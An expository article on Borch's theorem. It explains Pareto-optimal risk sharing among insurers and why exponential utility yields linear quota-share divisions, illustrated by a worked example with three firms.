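# Borch's theorem and Pareto-optimal risk sharing with exponential utility and jointly Gaussian losses

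## The setting: agents, losses and risk aversion

Borch's theorem, a result in the economics of risk, concerns a group of people or firms who each face an uncertain loss and can agree beforehand on how to share the losses. It gives a test for whether an agreement is Pareto optimal, meaning that no member could do better without another doing worse. If every member has an exponential utility function, under which wealth does not affect how a person regards a gamble, then each member's share in a Pareto-optimal agreement is a fixed fraction of the group's total loss, plus or minus a constant sum. If the losses also follow a joint Gaussian (normal) distribution, their means, variances and covariances are enough to calculate the value of each member's position.

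### The reinsurance problem

Karl Borch, a Norwegian economist, studied risk sharing through reinsurance, the cover that insurance companies buy for themselves. In *Reciprocal Reinsurance Treaties* (1960), he considered two companies, each with a portfolio of policies that will produce random claims. Without an agreement, each company pays its own claims, but the two are "completely free" to divide the total in any other way, and neither has to sign. In a perfect market, with every kind of cover on sale at a fixed price, they would have no reason to barter. Borch thought that real reinsurance was closer to a bargain counter, where two shoppers may well gain by swapping what they have picked up.

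The handbook chapter *Developments in Risk and Insurance Economics* traces the theorem to another of Borch's 1960 papers, written mainly for actuaries. Economists learned of it two years later from *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market* (Borch, 1962), which covers the case of many companies.

Actuaries had worked on related problems for two decades. In 1940 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti studied how much of each risk a single insurer should keep and how much it should pass to a reinsurer. Reinsurance makes ruin less likely but gives up some profit, so de Finetti looked for the safest choice at each level of expected profit. Pressacco, Serafini and Ziani (2019) explain in *De Finetti and Markowitz mean variance approach to reinsurance and portfolio selection* that he began with the probability of ruin and moved to the variance by assuming that the insurer's gain after reinsurance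 is normal. De Finetti's paper appeared in Italian, in an actuarial journal, at the start of the Second World War, and financial economists did not notice it. Harry Markowitz, who introduced mean-variance analysis to finance in 1952, later credited de Finetti with the essential idea in *De Finetti Scoops Markowitz*, though de Finetti solved only the case of uncorrelated risks and made a wrong conjecture about the correlated case.

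De Finetti then turned from the single insurer to the whole market. In work published in 1942, he concluded that it would be rational for insurers to reinsure one another by fixed fractions, as if all of them had joined a single world pool, as Ammeter, Depoid and de Finetti (1957) recall in *L'Etude mathématique des assurances non viagères dans l'Europe continentale occidentale*. Giuseppe Ottaviani refined the analysis in 1952. *Optimal Risk Exchanges* (Buhlmann and Jewell, 1979), which also credits Paolo Medolaghi, describes how such linear treaties work when losses are uncorrelated. The companies trade shares of one another's losses, reducing their variances, until each company holds one fixed fraction of everybody's losses. After that, one company can lower its variance only by raising another's. This scheme assumes that treaties are linear and measures risk only by variance. Borch allowed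 any treaty and derived its shape from the companies' attitudes to risk.

### Losses and divisions

There are n agents, who may be people, firms or insurers. Agent i's loss, X_i, is the random amount that agent i must pay if there is no agreement to share risk. Amounts are in millions and costs are positive, so a fire that costs a firm 3 million is a loss of 3. The total loss is S = X_1 + ... + X_n, and its variance is V.

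A division (Y_1, ..., Y_n) is a rule fixing what each agent pays in every outcome, subject to

Y_1 + ... + Y_n = S.

In a division of the total loss S, the agents' payments Y_i add up to S, so no money enters or leaves the group. One division has each agent pay its own loss, so Y_i = X_i. Another is a quota-share arrangement, in which each agent pays a fixed fraction of S (its quota share) plus a constant k_i (its side payment), with the fractions adding up to one and the side payments to zero. A third is a stop-loss treaty, in which agent 2 covers the part of agent 1's loss above a limit N in return for a premium P. Agent 1 then pays min(X_1, N) + P, and agent 2 pays the rest of S.

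The definition also admits treaties that transfer almost no risk. Borch gives a case from practice in which an insurer cedes part of its portfolio for a commission that shrinks as claims grow. Over a certain range of claims, the fall in commission exactly offsets the reinsurer's share of the claims, so the insurer pays all of its own claims plus a small fee. The actuary Benktander had called this an "Imperfect Nonsense Treaty".

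### Utility and risk aversion

To rank divisions of the losses, the agents must be able to compare random payments. Suppose an agent with wealth w has a utility function u that increases with wealth, and judges a random payment Y by its expected utility, E[u(w − Y)]. For example, suppose the agent has wealth 10 and u(x) = √x, and must pay 0 if a fair coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails. The agent's expected utility is (√10 + √6)/2, or about 2.81. Paying 2 for certain would give √8, or about 2.83, so the agent prefers the certain payment.

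It is less obvious that a company should have a utility function. Older actuarial theory instead maximised expected profit subject to a ceiling on the probability of ruin, which ignores most of the distribution and leaves the choice of ceiling to judgement. In *The Utility Concept Applied to the Theory of Insurance*, Borch considered an insurer with funds of 1.2 and expected claims of 1 that can reinsure any fraction of its portfolio. As the fraction rises from zero to one, expected profit falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and the probability of ruin falls from 30% to zero. These figures alone do not determine how much to reinsure, but under a quadratic utility function the best fraction is 86%.

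Borch's case for utility starts from how insurers set premiums. A company that names the lowest premium at which it will accept a risk has equated a random payment with a certain sum. Suppose it can do this for every risk, and that when it regards two risks as equivalent, it still does so after each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Its preferences then amount to maximising the expected value of some function u. The mixing condition is the contested assumption. Borch granted that it looks doubtful when the stakes include hanging or public disgrace, but thought the objection had little force in insurance, where the only outcomes are sums of money.

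Choosing the utility function is harder. Borch tried several in *Reciprocal Reinsurance Treaties* and found few of them plainly unreasonable, but they led to very different optimal treaties. The simple results for exponential utility therefore depend on the particular kind of agent that function describes.

The usual way to describe an agent's attitude is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion,

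r(w) = −u″(w)/u′(w).

The numerator measures how quickly an extra unit of money loses its value as wealth grows, and dividing by u′ removes the arbitrary units of utility. *de Finetti Bruno* (Lucarelli and Lunghini, 2020) points out that de Finetti formulated this measure in 1952, more than ten years before Kenneth Arrow or John Pratt, with whom textbooks associate it. For the square-root agent, r(w) = 1/(2w), which is 0.05 at wealth 10 and 0.005 at wealth 100. Risk tolerance is the reciprocal of r, in units of money. It rises from 20 at wealth 10 to 200 at wealth 100, so any given gamble matters less to this agent as wealth grows.

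Exponential utility removes that dependence. With

u(w) = −exp(−w/τ), τ > 0,

the first derivative is (1/τ) exp(−w/τ) and the second is −(1/τ²) exp(−w/τ). Minus their ratio is 1/τ at every level of wealth, so absolute risk aversion is constant and τ is the risk tolerance. No other kind of function has this property. If −u″/u′ = 1/τ everywhere, then the logarithm of u′ falls in a straight line with slope −1/τ. Hence u′ is a positive multiple of exp(−w/τ), and u is a constant minus a positive multiple of exp(−w/τ), which ranks all gambles in the same order as −exp(−w/τ).

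Each agent i has its own risk tolerance τ_i, and T is the sum of the tolerances over the group. An agent with exponential utility is indifferent between accepting and refusing an even chance of gaining τ_i or losing about 0.49τ_i, so a firm with a tolerance of 5 million would just about accept an even chance of winning 5 million or losing 2.45 million. *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (Smith, 2004) cites interviews with top executives in which the decision analyst Ronald Howard typically found tolerances near one-sixth of the book value of the firm's equity. At that ratio, a firm with a tolerance of 5 million would have about 30 million of equity.

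Constant risk aversion is hard to believe over large changes in wealth, because a firm that had grown a hundredfold would have to be exactly as averse to a loss of 1 million as before. The assumption is much easier to accept when the possible losses are small relative to the agent's wealth.

### Certainty-equivalent cost

The certainty-equivalent cost of a random payment is the sure payment that an agent finds exactly as bad. For the square-root agent, the coin toss between 0 and 4 has a certainty-equivalent cost of 2.13 at wealth 10 and 2.01 at wealth 100. With exponential utility, the cost c of a payment Y solves

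−exp(−(w − c)/τ) = E[−exp(−(w − Y)/τ)].

The factor exp(−w/τ) appears on both sides and cancels, leaving exp(c/τ) = E[exp(Y/τ)]. Taking logarithms gives

c = τ ln E[exp(Y/τ)].

Baton and Lemaire call the same quantity the exponential utility premium. It doesn't depend on the agent's wealth. The same coin toss, with an expected payment of 2, is now as bad as a certain payment of 2.87 for an agent with tolerance 2 and 2.39 for an agent with tolerance 5.

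The cost is never below the expected payment E[Y], because the exponential function is convex. Adding a constant k to the payment adds exactly k to the cost, so a side payment of 1 million is worth 1 million to whoever receives it, whatever other risks that agent carries. For a Gaussian payment, the cost is E[Y] + Var(Y)/(2τ).

The formula requires E[exp(Y/τ)] to be finite. If Y follows an exponential distribution with mean 2, a common textbook model for claims, the expectation is infinite for any agent whose tolerance is 2 or less, and such an agent would rather lose any fixed sum than bear the risk. For heavier-tailed losses, such as lognormal ones, the expectation is infinite at every tolerance.

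### Pareto optimality

A division is Pareto optimal if no other division makes one agent better off in expected utility without making another worse off. Gerber illustrates the idea in *Pareto-Optimal Risk Exchanges and Related Decision Problems* with a class that has taken several quizzes. A student is Pareto optimal if no classmate did at least as well on every quiz and better on at least one. If three students score (6, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 6) on two quizzes, all three are Pareto optimal. A fourth student with (2, 2) would not be, because the student with (3, 3) did better on both quizzes.

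The same comparison works for losses. Suppose two agents, each with tolerance 2, face losses of 0 or 4, decided by separate fair coin tosses. Without sharing, each bears a cost of 2.87. If they split the total evenly, each pays 0, 2 or 4 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the cost to each falls to 2.48, so having no agreement is not Pareto optimal.

Borch's theorem confirms that an even split is Pareto optimal here. It remains Pareto optimal if the first agent also pays the second 1 million, but the first agent's cost is then 3.48, compared with 2.87 without any sharing. Pareto optimality rules out waste but does not determine who benefits. Borch therefore added a separate requirement that no company end up worse off than it would be without a treaty.

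### Assumptions

Four assumptions hold until the discussion explicitly relaxes them.

1. All agents assign the same probabilities to the outcomes. The losses may depend on one another, provided that everyone agrees on how. Borch recognised how much rests on this: a company that suspects its partner of understating a risk may refuse to pool it, or may insist that the partner keep a part.
2. Agreements are enforceable. Once the losses are known, an agent with a small loss would often prefer to walk away, and this assumption prevents it. It also means that everyone can pay what they owe. Borch set insolvency aside while admitting that, with only two companies, it might be important.
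3. There are no limits on payments. An agent may owe more than its original loss, or may receive money when others lose.
4. Nobody can influence the losses. In practice, a firm that bears only a fraction of its own fire damage has less reason to buy sprinklers, a problem that insurers call moral hazard.

The agents' risk tolerances also stay fixed during the negotiations. The model has a single period, in which the agents sign a contract, the losses occur, and then everyone pays.

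### Three firms

One numerical example illustrates all the results. Firms A, B and C face losses with the same mean and standard deviation, and differ only in how much risk they can tolerate.

| Firm | Risk tolerance (τ_i) | Mean loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The tolerances sum to T = 10. The three losses are jointly Gaussian, meaning that any weighted sum of them is Gaussian, and they are independent unless stated otherwise. A Gaussian loss with these parameters is negative about 2% of the time, giving the firm a small gain. This is reasonable for a trading loss or a cost overrun, though it would be odd for fire claims.

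## Borch's theorem: the test for a Pareto-optimal division

Pareto optimality is awkward to check directly, because it requires comparing a division with every other division of the same losses. Borch's theorem replaces this comparison with a condition on the division itself. The condition uses each agent's marginal utility, u_i′(w_i − Y_i), which measures how much agent i would gain by paying slightly less in a particular outcome. A risk-averse agent's marginal utility is higher in outcomes that leave it poorer.

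### The condition

Suppose that n agents agree on the probabilities, and that each has a utility function u_i that is increasing, differentiable and strictly concave (so the agent is risk averse). A division (Y_1, ..., Y_n) is Pareto optimal if and only if there are positive constants λ_1, ..., λ_n such that

λ_1 u_1′(w_1 − Y_1) = ... = λ_n u_n′(w_n − Y_n)

in every outcome, ignoring outcomes with a combined probability of zero. The constants are the Pareto weights. They can differ between agents but not between outcomes, so the ratio of any two agents' marginal utilities must be constant. *Dynamic Pareto Optima in Multi-Period Pure-Exchange Economies* (2026) states the "Borch rule" in this form. Flåm (2016), in *Borch’s theorem, equal margins, and efficient allocation*, relates it to a general idea in economics, that competing uses of a resource should have equal marginal value.

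If the two agents in the earlier example, with tolerance 2 and losses of 0 or 4, are equally wealthy, their marginal utilities are proportional to exp(Y/2) with the same constant. Without sharing, agent 1's marginal utility is 7.4 times agent 2's when only agent 1 has a loss, and 0.14 times agent 2's when only agent 2 has one. No fixed weights can make their weighted marginal utilities equal in both outcomes, so the division fails the test. Under an even split, the ratio of agent 1's marginal utility to agent 2's is always 1. If agent 1 also pays agent 2 a fixed 1 million, their payments differ by 2 in every outcome and the ratio is always 2.7, so weights of 1 for agent 1 and 2.7 for agent 2 satisfy the condition.

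### Why the condition is sufficient

Let Y be a division that satisfies the condition, and let J be the common value of the weighted marginal utilities in a given outcome. Let Z be any other division. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so

u_i(w_i − Z_i) ≤ u_i(w_i − Y_i) + u_i′(w_i − Y_i)(Y_i − Z_i).

Now multiply each agent's inequality by λ_i and add them up. The final terms come to J times the sum of the differences Y_i − Z_i. That sum is zero, because the payments in both divisions add up to S. Therefore

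Σ λ_i u_i(w_i − Z_i) ≤ Σ λ_i u_i(w_i − Y_i)

in every outcome, and so also in expectation. If Z made one agent better off and none worse off, it would have the higher weighted sum of expected utilities, which is impossible.

Gerber uses this argument and adds that the inequality for expected utilities is strict unless Y and Z are the same division. Each set of weights therefore corresponds to at most one division. Niakh (2023), in *A fixed point approach for computing actuarially fair Pareto optimal risk-sharing rules*, describes J as a Lagrange multiplier, the weighted utility that the group loses when the total loss grows by one unit.

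The weights must all be positive. If one agent had a weight of zero, shifting more of the loss onto that agent would always raise the weighted sum, so the sum would have no maximum (Knispel, Laeven and Svindland, 2026, *Asymptotic Analysis of Risk Premia Under Linear Risk Sharing*).

### Why the condition is necessary

If the ratio of two agents' marginal utilities differs between outcomes, they can make a trade that helps both. Suppose that firms A and B, without firm C, face a total loss of 4 or 12 with equal probability and split it evenly. A has a risk tolerance of 2 and B has 3. Leaving out constant factors, A's marginal utility is 2.72 when the total loss is 4 and 20.09 when it is 12, while B's is 1.95 and 7.39. The ratio of A's to B's is therefore 1.40 when the loss is 4 and 2.72 when it is 12, so the even split is not Pareto optimal.

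A would pay up to 7.4 units more when the total is 4 in order to pay one unit less when the total is 12. B would take on that unit if B's own payment fell by more than 3.8 units when the total is 4. Suppose they trade at a rate of 5, so that B takes over 0.1 units of A's payment when the total is 12 and A takes over 0.5 units of B's when the total is 4.

| | Payment if total is 4 | Payment if total is 12 | Certainty-equivalent cost |
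|---|---|---|---|
| A, even split | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.868 |
| A, after the swap | 2.5 | 5.9 | 4.849 |
| B, even split | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.622 |
| B, after the swap | 1.5 | 6.1 | 4.607 |

A gains about 18,000 and B about 16,000, and no other agent's payment changes.

In general, let outcomes a and b have probabilities p_a and p_b, and write m_i(a) for agent i's marginal utility in outcome a. Suppose that agent 1 pays a small amount ε less in a and δ more in b, with agent 2 taking the other side. Both gain if

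p_a m_2(a) / (p_b m_2(b)) < δ/ε < p_a m_1(a) / (p_b m_1(b)).

Both agents use the same probabilities, so these cancel when the two ends are compared. A suitable rate exists whenever m_1(a)/m_2(a) is greater than m_1(b)/m_2(b). If it is less, the agents trade in the opposite direction. A Pareto-optimal division leaves no room for such trades, so the ratio of any two agents' marginal utilities must be constant. If agent i's marginal utility is always c_i times agent 1's, the weights λ_1 = 1 and λ_i = 1/c_i satisfy the theorem.

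When losses are continuous, as Gaussian losses are, any single outcome has probability zero, so the trade must cover many outcomes at once. Lemaire, in *Exchange de risques entre assureurs et theorie des jeux*, constructs such a trade from v = m_2 − k m_1, the part of company 2's marginal utility that is not proportional to company 1's, with k chosen so that E[v m_1] = 0. Company 1 takes over a small multiple of v from company 2's payment in return for a small fixed fee. To a first approximation, taking over v does not change company 1's expected utility, so the fee is a gain. Company 2's benefit before the fee is proportional to E[v²], which is positive unless the marginal utilities were already proportional. A small enough fee therefore leaves both companies better off.

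### Pooling

Once the weights are fixed, each agent's payment depends only on the total loss, regardless of who incurred it. A higher J means a higher marginal utility for each agent, and so a higher payment. The sum of the payments therefore rises with J, so only one value of J makes them add up to a given total, and that value determines each payment.

Averaging leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that A loses 6 and B loses 2, or the reverse, with equal probability, so the total is always 8. Without sharing, their certainty-equivalent costs are 4.87 and 4.62. If each pays 4 in both outcomes, each cost falls to 4. In general, if payments vary between outcomes with the same total loss, replacing each payment with its average over those outcomes makes every risk-averse agent whose payment varied better off, and the payments still add up to the total loss.

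Aase (1993), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Syndicate; Existence, Uniqueness and Characterization*, imagines the members handing their portfolios to a pool, whose clerk pays out according to the sharing rule. Many ordinary contracts do not divide losses this way. Under a stop-loss treaty on one company's claims, for example, that company's payment depends on its own loss and not only on the pooled total, so the treaty is generally not Pareto optimal when the reinsurer also has random losses.

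Economists call this result the mutuality principle. As *An ergodic theorem for multi-period mutual insurance* (2026) explains, pooling removes each agent's exposure to its own bad luck and leaves only the risk in the total. Robert Townsend proposed testing the principle in three poor villages in southern India. If households shared risk fully, a household's consumption would follow the village's total resources, and its own income would have no separate effect. *Pareto efficiency for the concave order and multivariate comonotonicity* (2009) notes that data usually do not show efficient sharing, possibly because the theory deals only with money, while people share several goods that are imperfect substitutes.

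### Payments rise with the total

Each agent also pays more when the total loss is larger. To find out how much more, write the payments as functions of the total s and differentiate

λ_i u_i′(w_i − Y_i(s)) = J(s).

Dividing the result by the original equation gives r_i Y_i′(s) = J′(s)/J(s), where r_i is agent i's absolute risk aversion at its remaining wealth. Risk tolerance is 1/r_i, so Y_i′(s) is the agent's tolerance times J′(s)/J(s). The slopes must add up to one, which gives

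Y_i′(s) = (agent i's risk tolerance) / (sum of all agents' risk tolerances).

In *A Theory of Insurance Premiums*, Borch (1985) derives the equivalent result for companies sharing a gain and observes that the risk tolerance of the market is the sum of its members' tolerances. A risk-neutral participant has infinite tolerance and should carry all the risk.

These slopes can change with the total. Borch's example pairs an agent with exponential utility and an agent with logarithmic utility, whose risk tolerance equals its remaining wealth. Suppose the exponential agent has a risk tolerance of 2, the logarithmic agent has wealth of 10, and the weights are set so that neither pays anything when the total is zero. The logarithmic agent then bears 10/12, or 83%, of the first small loss. Its payment is 5 when the total is 6.4, 9 when the total is 13.6, and 9.9 when the total is 19.1, at which point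 it bears about 5% of any further small loss. Its payment never reaches 10, so the arrangement resembles stop-loss cover.

Payments that all rise together are called comonotone. Denuit, Dhaene and colleagues (2024), in *Comonotonicity and Pareto optimality, with application to collaborative insurance*, link comonotone payments to a "no-sabotage" condition, which means that nobody profits when the group's losses grow. According to *Efficiency in Pure-Exchange Economies* (2024), the property also holds under several theories of choice more general than expected utility.

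Comonotonicity does not guarantee Pareto optimality in Borch's sense. The even split between A and B is comonotone, yet they found a trade that improved it. The even split does meet a weaker standard described by Denuit and colleagues, under which one payment beats another only if it has the same mean and every risk-averse agent would prefer it. A and B's trade changed the means, raising A's expected payment from 4 to 4.2, and it relied on their particular attitudes to risk.

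### The loss distributions drop out

Neither the condition nor the formula for the slopes contains the probability distribution of the losses. For given weights, the two agents in the logarithmic example would use the same rule for fires, shipwrecks or trading losses, however likely or closely related the losses were. In *Reciprocal Reinsurance Treaties*, Borch called it "remarkable" that the best type of treaty depends only on the companies' attitudes to risk, and that their portfolios matter only when they choose the weights.

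This result follows from the proof of sufficiency. The optimal division maximises the weighted sum of utilities separately in each outcome, so it also maximises the expected sum, whatever the probabilities. The distributions still determine how much each agent gains from the agreement, and hence which weights it would accept.

### History of the proof

In his 1960 proof for two companies, Borch considered a small change to a treaty. Let e be the extra amount that company 1 pays, which may vary with the losses. Company 1's expected utility changes by approximately −E[m_1 e] and company 2's by E[m_2 e]. If m_2 is always k times m_1, these changes have opposite signs, so no small change helps both companies. Checking small changes is enough because utility is concave. If some very different treaty were better for both companies, moving a small part of the way towards it would already be an improvement.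 Borch only sketched the proof of the converse, that m_2 must be a constant multiple of m_1 if the treaty is Pareto-optimal.

Wyler, in *Pareto Optimal Risk Exchanges and a System of Differential Equations*, credits the theorem to a different Borch paper of 1960, *The Safety Loading of Reinsurance Premiums*. Borch treated the case of many companies in 1962. William DuMouchel published another proof in 1968, with a condition for a solution to exist: it must be possible to choose weights so that the ranges of the weighted marginal utilities overlap.

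In 1985 Borch wrote that he had proved the result explicitly, but that it "is really contained in earlier work by Arrow". In Kenneth Arrow's 1953 model, money in each possible state of the world is a separate good. Borch's condition is then the usual condition for efficient exchange, that all traders value one good in terms of another at the same rate.

Later work reached the theorem by other routes. Hans Bühlmann had used it to derive the equations for the slopes, and Wyler started from those equations instead. Once the agents fix what each will pay when the total loss is zero, with these amounts adding to zero, the equations determine all the other payments. Wyler proved that each such choice gives exactly one Pareto-optimal division, and that every Pareto-optimal division arises this way. Cheung, Rong and Yam (2014) derived the theorem from the properties of comonotone payments in *Borch's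 Theorem from the perspective of comonotonicity*. Their proof avoids Kuhn–Tucker theory, the standard method for constrained maximisation, and does not require utility functions to be continuously differentiable everywhere.

### How much the premises matter

Borch's test relies on the agents' utility functions being concave. Suppose that two agents, each with wealth 4 and the convex utility function x², must share a sure loss of 4. An even split leaves each with 2, so their marginal utilities are equal and the split passes the test. But it gives each a utility of only 4, whereas tossing a coin to decide who pays the whole loss gives each an expected utility of 8.

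Concavity also ensures that every Pareto-optimal division maximizes some weighted sum of the agents' expected utilities. In Gerber's class, the student with quiz scores (3, 3) is Pareto optimal, but no weighting of the quizzes ranks that student first. The student outranks (6, 1) only if the second quiz counts for more than 1.5 times the first, and outranks (1, 6) only if the first counts for more than 1.5 times the second. This cannot happen in risk sharing, because agents can average any two divisions, and concavity gives each agent at least the average of its expected utilities under the two.

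The assumption that utility is differentiable matters less. Lemaire objected that it has no economic justification, and restated the theorem using the slope of the utility function to the right of each point. But he also found a case where the restated equations have no solution. Suppose that company 1's weighted marginal utility is exp(Y_1), while company 2 loses 3 units of weighted utility for each unit of money it pays and gains 2 for each unit it receives. Company 1 pays 0.69 when the total is below 0.69, and 1.10 when the total is above 1.10. Between those totals, no division makes the slopes equal, but a best division still exists, in which company 1 pays the whole loss. At a kink, the common value J only has to lie between the slopes on either side. Flåm's generalised derivatives allow for this extension.

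Finally, the solution must be interior, meaning that every agent could pay slightly more or slightly less. An agent at its limit may have a lower weighted marginal utility than the others and still be unable to take over any of their payments. Logarithmic utility avoids this problem because marginal utility becomes infinite as wealth approaches zero. Exponential utility also avoids it, since it allows any level of wealth, including negative wealth. Contractual limits on payments can still cause the problem.

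### A family of divisions

The theorem applies to any positive weights for which the equations have a solution, so it identifies a family of divisions, not a single one. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the division, which leaves n − 1 free numbers: one for two agents and two for firms A, B and C. Raising one agent's weight relative to the others lowers its payment in every outcome. Borch (1960) states this direction the wrong way round, but Lemaire correctly says that each company wants its own constant to be as large as possible.

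Equal weights are not inherently fairer than other weights, because the units of utility are arbitrary. Doubling an agent's utility function does not change its preferences, but it halves the weight needed to produce the same division. Lemaire interprets the weights as exchange rates between the companies' utilities that reflect their relative bargaining strength.

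## Why exponential utility makes the shares linear

Each agent bears a share of any extra loss in proportion to its risk tolerance. With exponential utility, risk tolerance is the same at every level of wealth, so each agent's payment rises linearly with the total loss. Solving Borch's condition gives the equation of that line and shows where the Pareto weights enter.

### The derivation

With utility −exp(−w/τ_i), agent i's marginal utility after paying Y_i is (1/τ_i) exp(−(w_i − Y_i)/τ_i). Borch's condition is therefore

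(λ_i/τ_i) exp(−w_i/τ_i) exp(Y_i/τ_i) = J,

where J is the same for every agent but may differ between outcomes. Only the last factor on the left is random. Writing g_i for the rest,

g_i exp(Y_i/τ_i) = J.

Take logarithms:

ln g_i + Y_i/τ_i = ln J.

Multiply by τ_i and rearrange:

Y_i = τ_i ln J − τ_i ln g_i.

Now add up over all the agents. The payments sum to S and the tolerances to T, so

S = T ln J − Σ τ_j ln g_j.

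Solve for ln J:

ln J = S/T + m, where m = (1/T) Σ τ_j ln g_j.

Finally, put this back into the expression for Y_i:

Y_i = (τ_i/T) S + k_i, where k_i = τ_i (m − ln g_i).

The side payments k_i sum to zero, because Σ τ_i m and Σ τ_i ln g_i both equal Tm. The Pareto weights and the agents' initial wealth appear only in g_i, so they affect the side payments but not the quota shares τ_i/T. Any side payments that sum to zero are possible, since the weights λ_i = τ_i exp((w_i − k_i)/τ_i) produce them.

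In *On Additive Premium Calculation Principles*, Gerber credits this result to Howard Raiffa's 1968 textbook *Decision Analysis* and notes that it also follows from Borch's theorem.

For firms A, B and C, with tolerances of 2, 3 and 5, the rule is

Y_A = 0.2 S + k_A, Y_B = 0.3 S + k_B, Y_C = 0.5 S + k_C.

If the total loss is 18 million instead of the expected 12 million, A pays an extra 1.2 million, B an extra 1.8 million and C an extra 3 million, regardless of which firm's losses caused the increase. Doubling A's Pareto weight leaves these 20, 30 and 50 per cent shares unchanged, but in every outcome A pays 1.11 million less, B pays 0.42 million more and C pays 0.69 million more.

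### Bargaining over money alone

Under this rule, agent i's certainty-equivalent cost is

τ_i ln E[exp(Y_i/τ_i)] = τ_i ln E[exp(S/T)] + k_i,

because Y_i/τ_i equals S/T plus a constant. Adding up over the agents removes the side payments and gives

total cost = T ln E[exp(S/T)].

Every Pareto-optimal division therefore has the same total cost. On a graph with one agent's cost on each axis, the Pareto-optimal divisions between two agents form a straight line, along which one agent's cost falls by as much as the other's rises. With three agents they form a plane. This frontier is flat when measured in money but curved when measured in expected utility. *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1989) describes the curved frontier as a contour of the product of the terms (−u_i) raised to the power τ_i.

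No other division has a lower total cost. Since exp(S/T) is the product of the terms exp(Y_i/T), Hölder's inequality (a standard bound on the expectation of a product) gives

E[exp(S/T)] ≤ Π E[exp(Y_i/τ_i)]^(τ_i/T)

for any division. Taking logarithms and multiplying by T turns the right-hand side into the sum of the agents' costs. The two sides are equal only if the ratios Y_i/τ_i differ from one another by constants, as they do under the quota shares above. This proves that the shares are optimal without using Borch's theorem.

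In the example where A and B share a total loss of 4 or 12 million without C, an even split costs them a combined 9.490 million, and the trade described earlier reduced this to 9.456 million. The optimal shares, 40% for A and 60% for B, reduce it to 9.454 million. These shares alone would make B worse off than an even split. If A also pays B 1.07 million, A's cost is 4.85 million and B's is 4.60 million, so both are better off.

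Agents with exponential utility therefore have no reason to bargain over the shares. If one of them proposed different shares, the others could offer the optimal ones with a side payment that left everyone better off. The agents only have to agree on how to divide a fixed sum, the pooling gain, which is the total cost when each agent stands alone minus the total cost under a Pareto-optimal division. For the two agents with tolerance 2 who each lose 0 or 4 on a coin toss, pooling reduces the total cost from 5.74 million to 4.96 million, a gain of about 0.77 million. *Utility Functions* (Gerber and Pafumi, 1998) defines the "synergy potential" of a group as the most money that someone could withdraw from it without making any member worse off than before the exchange. With exponential utility, this equals the pooling gain.

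The members can also share each risk under a separate contract instead of pooling them all in one. If A, B and C split every risk 20/30/50, each member's payments add up to the same total as under a single contract. With nonlinear sharing rules, separate contracts usually lose some of the gain from sharing, because each member's best share of one risk depends on how the other risks turn out.

### The group as one agent

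An agent with exponential utility and tolerance T who had to pay all of S would have a certainty-equivalent cost of T ln E[exp(S/T)], which equals the group's total cost. The group can therefore evaluate any risk as if it were that single agent.

Gerber reached this result by asking how several insurers should split a risk to offer a customer the lowest total premium. Suppose a customer wants A, B and C to take over a claim that is independent of their own losses and follows an exponential distribution with mean 2. A, with a tolerance of 2, could not accept this claim alone at any premium, and Gerber calls such a risk "uninsurable". To take the whole claim alone, B would need a premium of 3.30 million and C would need 2.55 million. Together, the three firms can take it for 2.23 million, of which A receives 0.45 million for bearing a fifth of the claim. The result does not require a Gaussian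 distribution, but E[exp(S/T)] must be finite. The group can meet this condition even when some members cannot meet it alone.

The group's tolerance also applies to new investments that the members will share. Pratt and Zeckhauser ask whether three oil companies must agree on how to divide costs and revenues before deciding whether to buy a lease. With exponential utility they do not have to, because the sign of the group's valuation is the same for every set of side payments. A project with an even chance of gaining 4 million or losing 2 million is as bad for A alone as a sure loss of 0.71 million, but it is worth 0.56 million to the three firms together. A firm that judged shared projects by its own tolerance would turn down some that could benefit everyone.

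### Independent risks add up

The calculation for the new claim did not include the firms' existing losses. It did not need to, because the expectation of a product of independent variables is the product of their expectations. If X and Z are independent,

τ ln E[exp((X + Z)/τ)] = τ ln E[exp(X/τ)] + τ ln E[exp(Z/τ)].

Gerber proved that this property is almost unique to exponential utility. Suppose an insurer charges the premium that gives it the same expected utility as refusing the risk. The premium for a sum of independent risks then equals the sum of their separate premiums only if the utility function is linear or exponential. For example, an insurer with square-root utility and wealth of 4 would charge 2.25 to cover a loss that is equally likely to be 0 or 4, but 4.60, more than twice as much, to cover two such independent losses.

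To prove this, Gerber scaled the utility function so that u(0) = 0 and u′(0) = 1. For a very small probability q of a claim of size z, the premium is then about −q u(−z). If premiums add, this determines the premium for a large number of independent claims of this kind. As the number grows and q shrinks, the number of claims approaches a Poisson distribution. The insurer must be indifferent to covering these claims at that premium, however many it expects, and this implies that

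u(−2z) − 2u(−z)u′(−z) + u″(0)u(−z)² = 0

for every claim size z. Only linear and exponential functions satisfy this equation.

Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, obtained a similar result without assuming expected utility. They studied rules that assign a sure value to every bounded risk, never give a better risk a lower value, and value a sum of independent risks at the sum of their values. Every such rule is a weighted average of exponential certainty equivalents, whose risk tolerances may differ and may be negative for agents who like risk. The average may also include the expected value and the best and worst possible outcomes.

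Heavy-tailed losses are a problem for this approach because their exponential cost is infinite. *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics* (Whitmeyer, 2026) shows that if an additive valuation must be finite for every risk with a finite variance, and must not improve when a risk becomes more spread out around the same mean, then it must be the mean minus a non-negative multiple of the variance. If it must also cover risks with a finite mean but infinite variance, it can only be the mean.

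Switching to mean and variance has its own drawback. Gerber gives the example of an insurer that charges the expected claim plus 0.3 times the variance. For a claim of 0 or 10 with equal probability, the premium would be 12.5, which is more than the largest possible claim. An exponential premium never exceeds the largest possible claim.

### Other utility functions

Several other utility functions produce linear sharing rules. Buhlmann and Jewell list them and credit the result to 1968 papers by Borch and Robert Wilson. For all of these functions, risk tolerance is linear in wealth. Economists call this family HARA, for hyperbolic absolute risk aversion.

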